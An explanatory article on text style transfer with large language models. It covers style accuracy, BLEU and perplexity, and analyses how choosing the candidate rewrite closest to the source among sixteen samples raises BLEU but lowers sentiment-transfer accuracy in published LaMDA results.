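# Choosing the output closest to the source: candidate selection by word overlap in text style transfer

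## Text style transfer, how it is scored, and how candidates are sampled

Text style transfer is the task of rewriting a text, usually a single sentence, in another style while keeping its content. The style can be formal, polite, positive, Shakespearean or nearly anything else a reader would notice. *Text Style Transfer*, a survey by Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020), describes an early system that turned modern English into Shakespeare's. Its builders trained a machine-translation program on 30,000 sentence pairs (for example, "he killed your relative" and "he slew thy kinsman") collected from modern translations of the plays.

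Large language models can transfer style without special training data. In *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) gave Google's LaMDA model a few sample rewrites of various kinds, followed by a plain instruction such as "more melodramatic", and the model rewrote sentences in the requested style. Because such a model samples its words partly at random, it can produce many different rewrites of one sentence. One simple way to choose among them is to keep the rewrite that shares the most wording with the original. When Reif and colleagues applied this rule to sixteen rewrites per sentence, overlap with human rewrites rose sharply and the share of outputs in the target style fell.

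### Sentiment, formality and detoxification

Sentiment transfer turns a positive sentence negative, or the reverse. Hu and colleagues give the source (the input sentence) "Everything is fresh and so delicious!", which one human writer turned into "Everything is stale and horrible." They acknowledge in their survey that it is debatable whether this is a change of style, since the rewrite asserts the opposite of the source. In practice, researchers in the field treat any label attached to a large collection of texts as a style. Star ratings provide such labels without extra annotation. The Yelp collection of restaurant reviews, the usual test dataset, holds about 382,000 positive and 252,000 negative texts. Keeping the content in this task means keeping the subject of the review while reversing the verdict.

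Formality transfer is closer to what most people mean by style. In an example from the same survey, "He loves you, too, girl...Time will tell." becomes "He loves you, as well. Time will tell." Changing a word or two is often not enough to make a sentence formal, because formality also depends on sentence structure, length, punctuation and capitalization. *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (2018) introduced the standard dataset, GYAFC, which has 110,000 pairs of informal and formal sentences.

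Detoxification removes insults and obscenities from a text but keeps its meaning. For example, *MultiParaDetox* (2024) includes a Russian comment whose neutral version translates as "and where was this hero before with his evidence?" The original is the same except for an obscenity in the middle. ParaDetox, an English collection, pairs 12,610 toxic sentences with neutral paraphrases, according to *GPT-DETOX* (2024).

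A reference is a human-written rewrite used as a standard for scoring. GYAFC and ParaDetox pair sentences with references. Nobody wrote a negative version of each positive Yelp review, so the Yelp data has references only for a test set of 1,000 sentences. This shortage explains much of how researchers score the task.

### Style accuracy, fidelity and fluency

A usable rewrite has to be in the target style, keep the rest of the meaning, and read naturally. Researchers score these separately because a system can manage two and fail at the third. Hu and colleagues imagine a system that turns "the pasta tastes bad!" into "the movie is great!", which is fluent and positive but changes the subject. Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, warned of the opposite failure, in which a system that puts too much emphasis on reconstructing its input scores well on content,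 and possibly on naturalness, with little or no change of style.

Style accuracy is the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the target style. The classifier is a separate, often small, model trained on labelled texts. Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023), in *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, reviewed 89 papers from leading conferences and found that 77 measured style strength automatically, most commonly with the classifiers TextCNN and fastText. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) describes classifiers as still the de facto method.

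The measure has two weaknesses. First, it scores each output as either a success or a failure. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025), for example, sets the cut-off at a probability of 0.5, so an output at 0.51 counts for as much as one at 0.99. Mir and colleagues proposed measuring how far the classifier's probabilities move between source and output instead. With TextCNN, this agreed slightly better with human ratings, at a correlation of 0.558 against 0.537. Second, classifiers make mistakes, and more on some styles than on others. Hu and colleagues report that TextCNN correctly classified 97.2% of validation texts from Yelp but only 83.4% from GYAFC. A gap of a few points between two systems on formality may therefore come from the classifier.

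Fidelity, or content preservation, is how far an output keeps the source's meaning apart from style. Researchers have not agreed on how to compute it. Ostheimer and colleagues counted 35 automatic metrics across 66 papers. Earlier researchers had checked only 15 of those metrics against human judgement. The two most common of the 35 are versions of BLEU, a score for shared wording. Some newer work adds scores from neural networks that compare sentences by meaning, but *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) still lists BLEU among the usual proxies for fidelity. Researchers still dispute how good a proxy it is.

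Fluency usually means perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. The model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability given the tokens before it. For an output $y$ of $m$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right).$$

If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which researchers treat as more fluent. The value depends on the language model used to calculate it. Reif and colleagues used a small version of GPT-2, while older papers often used models that count three-word sequences. The lowest value is not the best. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that the most probable text a model can generate tends to be repetitive, and that human writing is less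 predictable.

### BLEU by hand

Machine-translation researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 to compare a program's translation with a human one. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words: "changed hands" is a 2-gram and "joes has changed hands" a 4-gram. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the number of n-grams in the output that also occur in the comparison text, divided by the number of n-grams in the output. The count is clipped, so that a repeated n-gram earns credit only as many times as the comparison text contains it. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty, BP:

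$$\mathrm{BLEU} = 100\cdot \mathrm{BP}\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}, \qquad \mathrm{BP}=\min\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right),$$

where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the comparison text. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) gives an equivalent formula with logarithms and without the factor of 100.

In an example from Reif and colleagues, the task is to make a restaurant complaint positive. The source sentence is "ever since joes has changed hands it's just gotten worse and worse". The human reference replaces "worse and worse" with "better and better". The model's rewrite begins "the establishment has continued to provide excellent service" and ends "improving steadily since its change of ownership". The table lists scores against the source for the human reference, the model's rewrite and an unchanged copy, with words split at spaces.

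| Output | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | BLEU against the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 12/12 | 11/11 | 10/10 | 9/9 | 100 |
| Human rewrite | 10/12 | 8/11 | 7/10 | 6/9 | 72.9 |
| Model's free rewrite | 2/15 | 0/14 | 0/13 | 0/12 | 0 |

Ten of the human rewrite's twelve words match the source: the first nine and the "and" between the two uses of "better". Changing a word also changes every longer n-gram that contains it, so the precisions fall from 10/12 for single words to 6/9 for 4-grams. Their product is about 0.283, and its fourth root is 0.729. The rewrite is as long as the source, so the brevity penalty is 1. The free rewrite shares only the words "has" and "since" with the source and has no 2-grams in common with it, so the product of its precisions is zero.

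Clipping and the brevity penalty prevent some ways of inflating the score. An output that repeats "worse" twelve times would get a 1-gram precision of 2/12, because the source contains the word only twice. An output that copies only the first six words of the source would have perfect precisions, but a brevity penalty of $e^{-1}$ would reduce its score to 37. Added words also lower the score, because they enlarge the denominators of the precisions. A full copy of the complaint followed by four unrelated words scores 72.2, about the same as the human rewrite that did what the task required.

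The same formula gives two metrics. Source-BLEU compares the output with the source, and reference-BLEU compares it with one or more human references. *Style Transformer* (2019) calls them self-BLEU and ref-BLEU, and other papers follow it, though "Self-BLEU" also names an unrelated measure of how much a model's outputs resemble one another. Source-BLEU needs no human rewrites, so it can be computed for any dataset.

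Reference-BLEU has the advantage of comparing an output with a successful human rewrite, but people rewrite the same sentence in different ways. Two of the negative versions written for "Everything is fresh and so delicious!" are "Everything was so stale." and "Everything is stale and tastes bad.", which have two words in common. For *IMaT* (2019), crowdworkers wrote four new references for each Yelp test sentence, which already had one. The researchers then scored one of the five, picked at random, against the other four. The average was 52.63, so even a competent human scores far below 100. *TextSETTR* (2020) argues that this variation makes BLEU against a single reference less informative than source-BLEU, and also found the two highly correlated on Amazon reviews. They can correlate when the reference stays very close to the source, as it does for the restaurant complaint. The unchanged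 complaint, still negative, scores 72.9 against its reference, while the model's free and positive rewrite scores 0 against both the source and the reference.

### What the settings do to a sentence's score

BLEU has several settings, and authors often don't report them. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one translation system's output under common ways of splitting text into tokens and found differences of up to 1.8 points. He released a program, SacreBLEU, to standardize the settings. Ostheimer and colleagues found no style-transfer paper among their 89 that fully specified its BLEU settings.

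The effect can be larger on single sentences. Splitting "it's" into two tokens raises the score of the human rewrite of the complaint from 72.9 to 75.4. Adding a full stop to the end of both sentences and counting it as a token gives a score of 68.1.

The other problem is that BLEU is zero when a text has no 4-gram match. This is rare when BLEU scores a whole document, as it was designed to do, because it adds up the matches over many sentences before dividing. But a rule that chooses among rewrites of one sentence has to score each rewrite alone, and zeros are then common. Smoothing replaces the zero match counts with small positive values. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) tested seven smoothing methods on translations into English. All seven raised the rank correlation with human judgements of single sentences, from 0.165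 without smoothing to between 0.224 and 0.236, which is still low.

Counting the missing matches as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 gives the free rewrite of the complaint a score of about 3.1. Adding 1 to the matches and totals for 2-grams and up gives it about 8.4. Both scores are far below 73, so smoothing doesn't change which of the three sentences is closest to the source. Smoothing matters when every rewrite is loose, because without it they could all tie at zero and the choice among them would be arbitrary.

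### How sampling makes candidates differ

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source, the instruction and the text so far. Always taking the most probable token would produce the same rewrite on every run. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs differ. The differences compound because each choice alters the probabilities at every later step. A rewrite that opens with "ever since joes" can easily keep following the source, while one that opens with "the establishment" has already departed from it.

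Sampling from the full distribution produces incoherent text, which Holtzman and colleagues traced to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often. There are three common remedies.

- Temperature $t$ divides the model's raw scores by $t$ before converting them to probabilities. This is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/t$ and rescaling. Values below 1 favour the likely tokens.
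- Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, drops the rest and rescales.
- Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales.

Suppose that after "it's just gotten" a model had only four possible next words, with the probabilities in the second column.

| Next word | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
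|---|---|---|---|---|
| better | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| worse | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| nicer | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.17 |
| busier | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k sampling always keeps the same number of tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps fewer when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens and more when it is spread out. Reif and colleagues used top-k with k = 40 for LaMDA, and nucleus sampling with p = 0.6 for OpenAI's GPT-3. The GPT-3 setting is fairly restrictive, because any token with a probability of 0.6 or more is certain to be chosen.

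The sampling settings determine how much the candidates differ. At a very low temperature, the rewrites would be nearly identical, and any selection rule would return much the same sentence. Looser settings produce a wider range, from near-copies to free paraphrases, but also more failures.

### Best-of-n selection

The candidate pool is the set of rewrites that a model samples for one source. Best-of-n selection, also called reranking or rejection sampling, takes a source $x$, a number $n$ and a scoring function $s$, and runs as follows.

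1. Sample $n$ candidates $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from the model, given $x$ and the target style.
2. Compute the score $s(x, y_i)$ of each candidate.
3. Find the candidate with the highest score.
4. Return it and discard the others.

The model itself does not change. All of the selection happens in the scoring function, and one can put anything there: a classifier's probability, a fluency score, a rating from another model. The overlap rule puts source-BLEU there. With $C(x)$ for the pool,

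$$\hat{y} = \underset{y \,\in\, C(x)}{\arg\max}\; \mathrm{BLEU}(y, x),$$

where the source $x$ takes the place of the comparison text. The target style does not appear in this expression. It affects the result only through step 1, by way of the instruction that the model received. If the three outputs in the worked example made up a pool, the rule would return the unchanged complaint.

Human raters judged the rewrites from Reif and colleagues' model close to the source in meaning, but the rewrites had low reference-BLEU. Reif and colleagues did not consider this an inherent problem. They offered the rule as an easy way to raise reference-BLEU when comparing with earlier systems, and as a reasonable choice for applications where the wording should stay close to the source. They selected candidates by source-BLEU and reported reference-BLEU, style accuracy and perplexity.

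## Results of choosing the closest of sixteen outputs

Reif and colleagues posted their paper in 2021 and presented it at a meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Dublin in May 2022. They wanted to know whether prompting could get a large language model to rewrite text in any style a user might name, without seeing examples of that style. They cover selection by overlap in a short passage and one table in an appendix. They used it to address the low reference-BLEU of rewrites that human raters had scored highly.

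### Three ways of prompting LaMDA

The experiment used two versions of LaMDA, each with 137 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The base model had learned from public web pages, including forums and Wikipedia. The dialogue model was the base model trained further on a curated set of conversations. Both had to reverse the sentiment of Yelp reviews.

Reif and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the source sentence and an instruction, such as "Here is a rewrite of the text, which is more positive". Models of that period often failed to treat this as a request for a rewrite. When asked to make "that is an ugly dress" more positive, the dialogue model might reply "Sounds like you are a great writer!" A five-shot prompt avoids this by first showing five finished examples of the same task, in this case reviews with their sentiment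 already reversed, but somebody has to supply new examples for every style.

The augmented zero-shot prompt was the paper's own proposal. It also shows the model finished rewrites, but its seven examples are in styles unrelated to the one the user wants and stay the same for every task. One makes the text about France, changing "next to the path" to "next to la Seine". Another makes it more flowery, changing "the bell ringing" to "the peales of the jangling bell". Others make a sentence scarier, move it to a circus or work in the word "snow", and none turns a complaint into praise. The examples show the model the format, which is a text in curly braces, a description of the change, and a rewrite in curly braces. The user's own sentence and instruction come last. The braces also let a program find the rewrite in the model's response, and a response without them scored zero.

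On Yelp, switching from the zero-shot prompt to the augmented one raised the dialogue model's style accuracy from 59.1% to 90.6% and the base model's from 69.7% to 79.6%. Accuracy with five-shot prompting was a few points higher, at 94.3% for the dialogue model and 83.2% for the base model. In a separate test on six unusual styles, such as "more melodramatic" and "include a metaphor", the dialogue model failed to return a valid response 25.4% of the time with the zero-shot prompt and 0.6% with the augmented one.

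### Why the BLEU scores were low

With the augmented prompt, the base model's rewrites had a reference-BLEU of 16.1 and the dialogue model's had 10.4. Reif and colleagues compared these with eight older systems, each trained specifically for the task. Seven of them scored above 10.4, and the top two, Dual RL (a system trained by reinforcement learning) and Style Transformer, scored about 55. The order was nearly reversed for style accuracy. The dialogue model beat all eight systems on that measure, one of them by only a tenth of a point.

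They explained the low BLEU by saying that the model tended to add information and used different words from the human writers even where the meaning was close. BLEU penalises both. Their length measurements support the first explanation, although these come from the six unusual styles, not from Yelp. The sources there averaged 75 characters, the human rewrites 107, and the augmented prompt's outputs 133, while the plain zero-shot outputs averaged only 81. Some of the added detail may come from the sample rewrites in the prompt, which also add detail. For example, one changes "against the tree" to "against the snow-covered bark of the tree".

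The human raters, by contrast, scored how well each rewrite kept the meaning, on a scale up to 100, and were told to accept extra information as long as the people, events and objects stayed the same. One of the sample ratings they received gave the full 100 to "The store was really horrible; it took forever to do my shopping" as an angrier rewrite of "I love this store". The two sentences share only the word "store", so the rewrite's BLEU without smoothing would be zero. The high ratings for meaning therefore depend partly on a lenient definition of meaning, and raters told to penalise invented details would have given lower ones.

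This helps explain why Reif and colleagues were not concerned about low BLEU. They recommended selection only for comparisons with earlier systems and for cases where the wording should stay close to the source. Their trial of a writing tool shows how much the second condition matters. Thirty members of a creative writing group used the tool to write short stories and made 333 requests for rewrites, including "to be less diabolical" and "to be about mining". One user asked for a more emotional version of "But Sally remained unmoved—and lonely." and accepted a passage about tears rolling down a cheek, which shares almost no words with the original. Another accepted a rewrite that kept most of a speech word for word but changed the ending to send the speaker into the mines. Choosing the output with the most word overlap would have suited the second user much better than the first.

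### The scores before and after selection

The table lists Reif and colleagues' scores without and with selection. The last column gives the loss in style accuracy divided by the gain in reference-BLEU.

| Model and prompt | Style accuracy (%) | Reference-BLEU | Perplexity | Accuracy points lost per BLEU point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, zero-shot | 69.7 → 31.4 | 28.6 → 61.5 | 397 → 354 | 1.16 |
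| Base, five-shot | 83.2 → 61.5 | 19.8 → 55.6 | 240 → 306 | 0.61 |
| Base, augmented zero-shot | 79.6 → 65.0 | 16.1 → 49.3 | 173 → 292 | 0.44 |
| Dialogue, zero-shot | 59.1 → 46.8 | 17.6 → 24.2 | 138 → 166 | 1.86 |
| Dialogue, five-shot | 94.3 → 81.3 | 13.6 → 47.6 | 126 → 345 | 0.38 |
| Dialogue, augmented zero-shot | 90.6 → 73.7 | 10.4 → 40.6 | 79 → 184 | 0.56 |

BLEU rose and accuracy fell in all six rows. In five of them, BLEU rose by 30 to 36 points. The accuracy losses varied much more, from 12.3 to 38.3 points.

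Choosing the closest output lowered accuracy, which means that failed rewrites were chosen more often than they would have been at random. A choice unrelated to sentiment would have left accuracy unchanged on average, because all sixteen samples come from the same prompt. With the dialogue model and the five-shot prompt, 18.7% of selected outputs missed the target sentiment, against 5.7% of ordinary ones, or 3.3 times as many. In the other rows, the share of failures grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.8. This is probably because a rewrite that doesn't change the verdict keeps more of the source's words.

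Which row did worst depends on the measure. The dialogue model's five-shot row lost the least accuracy per BLEU point gained, 0.38 points, but its failures increased by the largest factor. It started with so few failures that tripling them lowered its accuracy by only 13 points. Someone who wants a good average over a test set might accept that trade. For someone who relies on each rewrite being right, it is a serious loss when the error rate rises from one in eighteen to nearly one in five.

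The zero-shot base model is the extreme case. After selection, the classifier still assigned 68.6% of its outputs to the original sentiment, yet its reference-BLEU of 61.5 was higher than that of any trained system in the comparison. It was also higher than the 52.63 that human rewrites averaged against one another in the IMaT study. The references and settings differ between the two papers, so a small gap would mean little, but a system that leaves most reviews unreversed should not score anywhere near people who reversed them.

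In the dialogue model's zero-shot row, the rule gained only 6.6 BLEU points and lost 12.3 points of accuracy. The ratio of accuracy lost to BLEU gained, 1.86, is high mainly because the gain is so small. Reif and colleagues offer no explanation. Invalid responses may be the cause, since they leave the rule fewer outputs to choose from, but they would have to cluster on particular sentences. If a quarter of responses failed at random, all sixteen outputs for a sentence would almost never be invalid. Another possibility is that this model, given a bare instruction, rarely stayed close to the source in any of its sixteen attempts. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

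### A different place among the older systems

Selecting the closest of sixteen outputs made the dialogue model with the augmented prompt score like a fairly ordinary sentiment-transfer system. Ranked with the eight trained systems, it comes eighth of nine on reference-BLEU and first on style accuracy without selection. With selection, it comes third on BLEU, behind only Dual RL and Style Transformer, and sixth on accuracy. Reif and colleagues used the unselected scores in their main comparison and put the selected ones in the appendix.

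The researchers did not apply selection to GPT-3, but its largest version, with the augmented prompt, had an accuracy of 74.1%, a reference-BLEU of 43.8 and a perplexity of 231. LaMDA's dialogue model reached roughly this balance only with selection, scoring 73.7%, 40.6 and 184. It's hard to say what kept GPT-3 closer to the references, because the models differ in training and the researchers sampled from GPT-3 with a more restrictive setting. A smaller GPT-3 model, called curie, had a higher BLEU than the largest one, 48.3, but an accuracy of only 53.0%. A high BLEU score can therefore go with frequent failure to change the sentiment when comparing different systems, as well as when comparing outputs within one pool.

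Perplexity rose in five of the six rows and nearly tripled in the dialogue model's five-shot row. This would usually mean that the selected rewrites were less fluent, but it is at least as plausible that they kept more of the source's quirks. Yelp test sentences are informal and contain stray spaces and detached punctuation, which are hard for a language model to predict. LaMDA's free rewrites are smoother, and choosing the output closest to the source also favours these quirks. The one exception fits this explanation, since the base model's zero-shot outputs had the highest perplexity of the six before selection, and it fell from 397 to 354. Even after selection, every LaMDA row had a lower perplexity than the best trained system, which scored 424.

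### The same outputs scored again

Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and Jurafsky (2022) repeated the selection on LaMDA's outputs in *Prompt-and-Rerank*. They were testing their own selection method, which also takes style and fluency into account, and wanted a fair comparison with earlier work. Reif and colleagues had put their prompts and results online, on the page *Zero Shot Arbitrary Text Style Transfer*. Suzgun and colleagues took these outputs, removed stray spaces and similar faults, and recomputed every score. They converted all the text to lower case and used SacreBLEU, the standardised BLEU program. For style accuracy they trained a classifier on Yelp data, where Reif and colleagues had used a ready-made one. They also measured source-BLEU, which the original table omits.

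| Prompt | Style accuracy (%) | Reference-BLEU | Source-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented zero-shot | 85 → 63 | 5.3 → 19.8 | 9.2 → 45.1 | 33 → 55 |
| Five-shot | 93 → 78 | 6.7 → 23.2 | 11.2 → 48.3 | 43 → 77 |

The result holds with a different classifier, BLEU program and text cleaning. Accuracy fell by 22 points with the augmented prompt and by 15 with the five-shot prompt. Source-BLEU, the score that selection maximises, rose more than fourfold with both prompts. The ordinary outputs shared very little wording with their sources. The selected outputs overlapped with their sources about as much as those of B-GST, one of the trained systems (46.5), and less than those of Dual RL (58.9). Their averages of 45 and 48 are far below the 100 that an exact copy would score, so most of the selected outputs cannot have been exact copies.

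Suzgun and colleagues do not say which version of LaMDA the rows describe, but the accuracies suggest it is the dialogue model. Their five-shot figures of 93% and 78% are close to the dialogue model's 94.3% and 81.3% in the original table, where the base model scored 83.2% and 61.5%.

If that is right, selection appears to lose much more accuracy for each point of reference-BLEU gained on the new scale. The loss rises from 0.56 to 1.5 points for the augmented prompt and from 0.38 to 0.9 for the five-shot prompt. Most of the difference comes from the BLEU scale. Dual RL's reference-BLEU fell by a little over half, from 55.1 in the original comparison to 25.9 in the new one, and the gains from selection shrank in nearly the same proportion, from 30.2 to 14.5 and from 34.0 to 16.5. The choice of references may be part of the cause. Suzgun and colleagues had one human rewrite per sentence, and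 BLEU scores run higher when an output can match any of several. The ratios are therefore useful for comparing rows within a table, but a figure such as 0.4 points of accuracy per BLEU point can't be assumed to hold in another paper.

Perplexity still rose with cleaned text, so stray spaces and detached punctuation were not the whole cause of the rise. It rose less, to 1.7 and 1.8 times the original value, compared with 2.3 and 2.7 times for the dialogue model. Part of this difference may come from the larger version of GPT-2 that Suzgun and colleagues used to measure perplexity. The remaining rise could come from the informality of the reviews, or from awkward sentences in which the model changed one word and left the words around it unchanged.

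### Source or reference, and which direction

Suzgun and colleagues call the selected setting in the second study an "oracle", which raises a doubt about what the study measured. In machine learning, an oracle usually has access to the right answers, which here would be the human references. Choosing the candidate closest to a reference is a different rule from choosing the one closest to the source, and nobody could use it outside a test set.

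The evidence suggests that the candidates were compared with the source rather than with references. In a table note, Suzgun and colleagues say they chose the best candidate by SacreBLEU where Reif and colleagues had used BLEU, and they mention no other change to the rule. The scores also fit this reading. The selected LaMDA outputs' reference-BLEU is 44% of their source-BLEU with the augmented prompt and 48% with the five-shot prompt. The figure is also 44% for Dual RL and 48% for GPT-J, which Suzgun and colleagues ran themselves, and neither model's outputs were chosen by closeness to a reference. Selection by references should have made LaMDA's reference-BLEU unusually high relative to its source-BLEU, but it isn't. However, the paper never states which text the candidates were compared with.

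The table also doesn't show which way the sentiment changed. The Yelp test set has 500 positive and 500 negative sentences. The rows for the paper's own two models, GPT-J and GPT-2-XL, repeat their results for turning positive reviews negative, while the row for Dual RL is an average over both directions. LaMDA's rows are probably averages too, since they also come from published outputs. GPT-J had an accuracy of 87% from positive to negative but only 65% from negative to positive, an average of 76%. LaMDA's selected five-shot outputs scored 78%, so GPT-J is well ahead on the first figure but slightly behind on the average. The fall in LaMDA's accuracy with selection is more reliable, provided that the selected and unselected rows cover the same sentences.

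The original table doesn't separate the two directions either, and the gap between GPT-J's two figures suggests that separating them could matter. If a model does worse in one direction, its pools for that direction will contain more failures that the overlap rule could pick. The dialogue model's average loss of 17 points with the augmented prompt might be 10 in one direction and 24 in the other, or 17 in both.

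### Sixteen candidates from one dataset

Reif and colleagues give no error bars for their automatic scores, but chance in the choice of test sentences is unlikely to explain the losses in accuracy. If they scored all 1,000 sentences, the standard error of each accuracy figure is at most 1.6 points, and the smallest loss in the table is 12.3 points.

The paper's test of four wordings of the augmented prompt gives a better idea of the noise. Asking for "happier" or "sadder" text instead of "more positive" or "more negative" lowered the base model's accuracy from 76.3% to 62.6%, nearly as large a drop as selection caused with the same model and kind of prompt. For the dialogue model, accuracy varied by less than 5 points across the four wordings. BLEU varied by less than 2 points for both models. Wording cannot explain the losses from selection, because each selected output came from the same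 prompt as the ordinary outputs it was compared with, but the exact size of those losses could change with a different wording. The base model's accuracy with "more positive/negative" also differs between this test (76.3%) and the main results (79.6%), and the paper does not explain why.

A more important gap is that both studies compare a single output with the closest of sixteen and test no number of candidates in between. Most of the accuracy loss may come from the first few extra candidates, or accuracy may fall steadily up to the sixteenth. The results are compatible with either pattern, so they don't show whether using only a few candidates would give slightly more overlap with little loss of accuracy.

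The selection results also cover only sentiment. Reif and colleagues had human raters judge formality transfer, but they did not publish selected outputs for it. For the unusual styles, such as adding a metaphor, classifiers for calculating the same scores were not always readily available. The models date from 2021, when getting a valid rewrite from a bare instruction was hard enough to motivate a paper. A current model's pool could contain fewer failures for the rule to pick. The dialogue model with five examples had the highest accuracy in the table both before and after selection, but selection still lowered it by 13 points, to 81.3%.

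Human ratings of the selected outputs would have been the most useful addition. The raters in the original study judged the ordinary outputs, and the selected ones have only automatic scores. Readers might well prefer a selected rewrite that reverses the verdict and otherwise follows the source closely to a freer one with invented details. For the dialogue model with the augmented prompt, about 74% of the selected outputs did reverse the verdict, according to the classifier. Reference-BLEU can't establish whether readers would find those rewrites more faithful than the ones they replaced, or whether the improvement would make up for the additional failures, because it also counts shared words.

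## Why unchanged copies win, and how this varies by style

One Yelp reviewer in the test set complained that the staff were "always rude in their tone and always have shitty customer service!" The sentence makes two complaints, so turning it positive takes at least two changes. *Style Transformer* lists rewrites of it by several systems and a human writer. The table gives source-BLEU for three of those rewrites and for an unchanged copy, calculated without smoothing and with punctuation marks counted as tokens.

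| Output | Complaints removed | Source-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 0 of 2 | 100 |
| ControlledGen (an older system): "rude" becomes "good" | 1 of 2 | 82.7 |
| The paper's own system: "rude" becomes "nice", "shitty" becomes "provides" | 2 of 2 | 54.5 |
| Human rewrite, which begins "such nice customer service" | 2 of 2 | 0 |

Source-BLEU ranks outputs in almost the reverse of the order a user would want. A pool of sixteen samples can contain copies, small edits and free rewrites. The overlap rule returns a copy if there is one, because a copy gets the maximum score of 100. Otherwise, a half-finished edit scores higher than a finished one.

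The score is only a rough measure of how much an edit changes. In a twelve-word sentence with no repeated words, replacing the last word gives a source-BLEU of 90.4, but replacing the sixth gives 73.5, because a word in the middle belongs to more n-grams. Inserting "not" in the middle gives 76.1. Replacing the third, sixth and ninth words gives zero even though nine of the twelve words are the same, because no run of four original words survives. A rewrite with a few scattered changes therefore scores much like a free paraphrase. In styles that require such changes, successful rewrites rank low, while copies still rank first.

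### How a rare copy becomes a common result

Suppose that each candidate is an unchanged copy with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that none of $n$ candidates is a copy is $(1-p)^n$. The rule returns a copy in every other case, so

$$\Pr(\text{the rule returns a copy}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of samples that are copies | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 15% |
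| 5% | 5% | 19% | 56% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 97% |

A model that copies its input one time in twenty would look reliable to someone reading single outputs. But if it generated sixteen candidates for each input and the one closest to the source were kept, more than half of the results would be copies. When the probability $p$ that a single candidate is a copy is very small, the chance of ending up with a copy grows almost in proportion to the number of candidates.

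The formula also assumes that $p$ is the same for every source sentence, which is unlikely. A model may copy some sentences often and others never. If half the sentences had a copy rate of 10% and the other half a rate of zero, the average would still be 5%, but the rule would return copies for 41% of sentences instead of 56%. If the model always copied one sentence in twenty and never copied the rest, the rule would return copies for only 5%, the same as without selection. The table therefore gives the maximum share of copies that selection can return at a given average rate.

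Exact copies can't fully explain LaMDA's losses, because the source-BLEU of the selected outputs was too low. But the same arithmetic applies to any failed rewrite that ranks above all the successful ones, such as the half-finished edit in the first table. With the five-shot prompt, LaMDA's dialogue model failed on 5.7% of ordinary outputs. If every failure outranked every success, and failures were spread evenly over the sentences, selection would have raised that rate to 61%, but it rose only to 18.7%. So either many of the failures were not especially close to the source, or they were concentrated on a few difficult sentences. If just 1.3% of samples were failures that outranked every success, that would be enough to produce the observed rate.

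### Whether weaker prompts lose more

Selection should do more damage when the prompt is weak, because a model that hasn't picked up the task may copy the source text. This is an inference, as Reif and colleagues did not report how many of their candidates were copies, and their results only partly fit it. With a bare instruction, the base model lost 38 points of accuracy, the most of any setting, but the dialogue model lost 12, the least.

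The base model's scores look like the result of copying. Even before selection, its outputs had the highest reference-BLEU of the six settings, and a copy rate of only 7% among its samples would be enough to explain the 68.6% failure rate after selection. The dialogue model's reference-BLEU, however, was only 24.2 after selection, which is hard to reconcile with a large share of copies. The overlap rule favors only failures that stay close to the source, and a weak prompt can produce either copies or text quite unlike the source, such as the dialogue model's conversational replies.

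Suzgun and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They gave GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, four examples and one of four prompt wordings, then averaged the results over both directions of sentiment. The best wording, which named both styles (a text that is negative, a rewrite that is positive), had an accuracy of 79.5% and a source-BLEU of 27.0. Describing the source as "not positive" instead lowered accuracy to 52.0% and raised source-BLEU to 40.6, so the outputs copied more of the source and changed its sentiment less often. But describing the target as "not negative" also lowered accuracy, to 66.5%, with hardly any change in overlap (28.1). GPT-2-Small, with 117 million parameters, was the only model that did consistently badly, and it copied long sections of the input more often than the others. Suzgun and colleagues had already picked each output from three candidates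 with their own method, so these results don't show raw copying rates.

### Why closeness to the source raises reference-BLEU

The overlap rule does not use human references, yet selection raised reference-BLEU for every LaMDA prompt because people who rewrite a sentence keep most of its words. *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer* (Sudhakar, Upadhyay and Maheswaran, 2019) reports that human rewrites had a source-BLEU of 58.1 for Yelp, 70.5 for Amazon product reviews, and 36.4 for image captions that writers had made romantic or humorous. BLEU scores run high in that paper, which gives the DeleteAndRetrieve system a source-BLEU of 58.0 on Yelp, while *Style Transformer* gives the same system 29.1. The three figures for human rewrites are still comparable with one another. They imply that moving an output towards the source also moves it towards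 the reference, and more so for product reviews than for captions.

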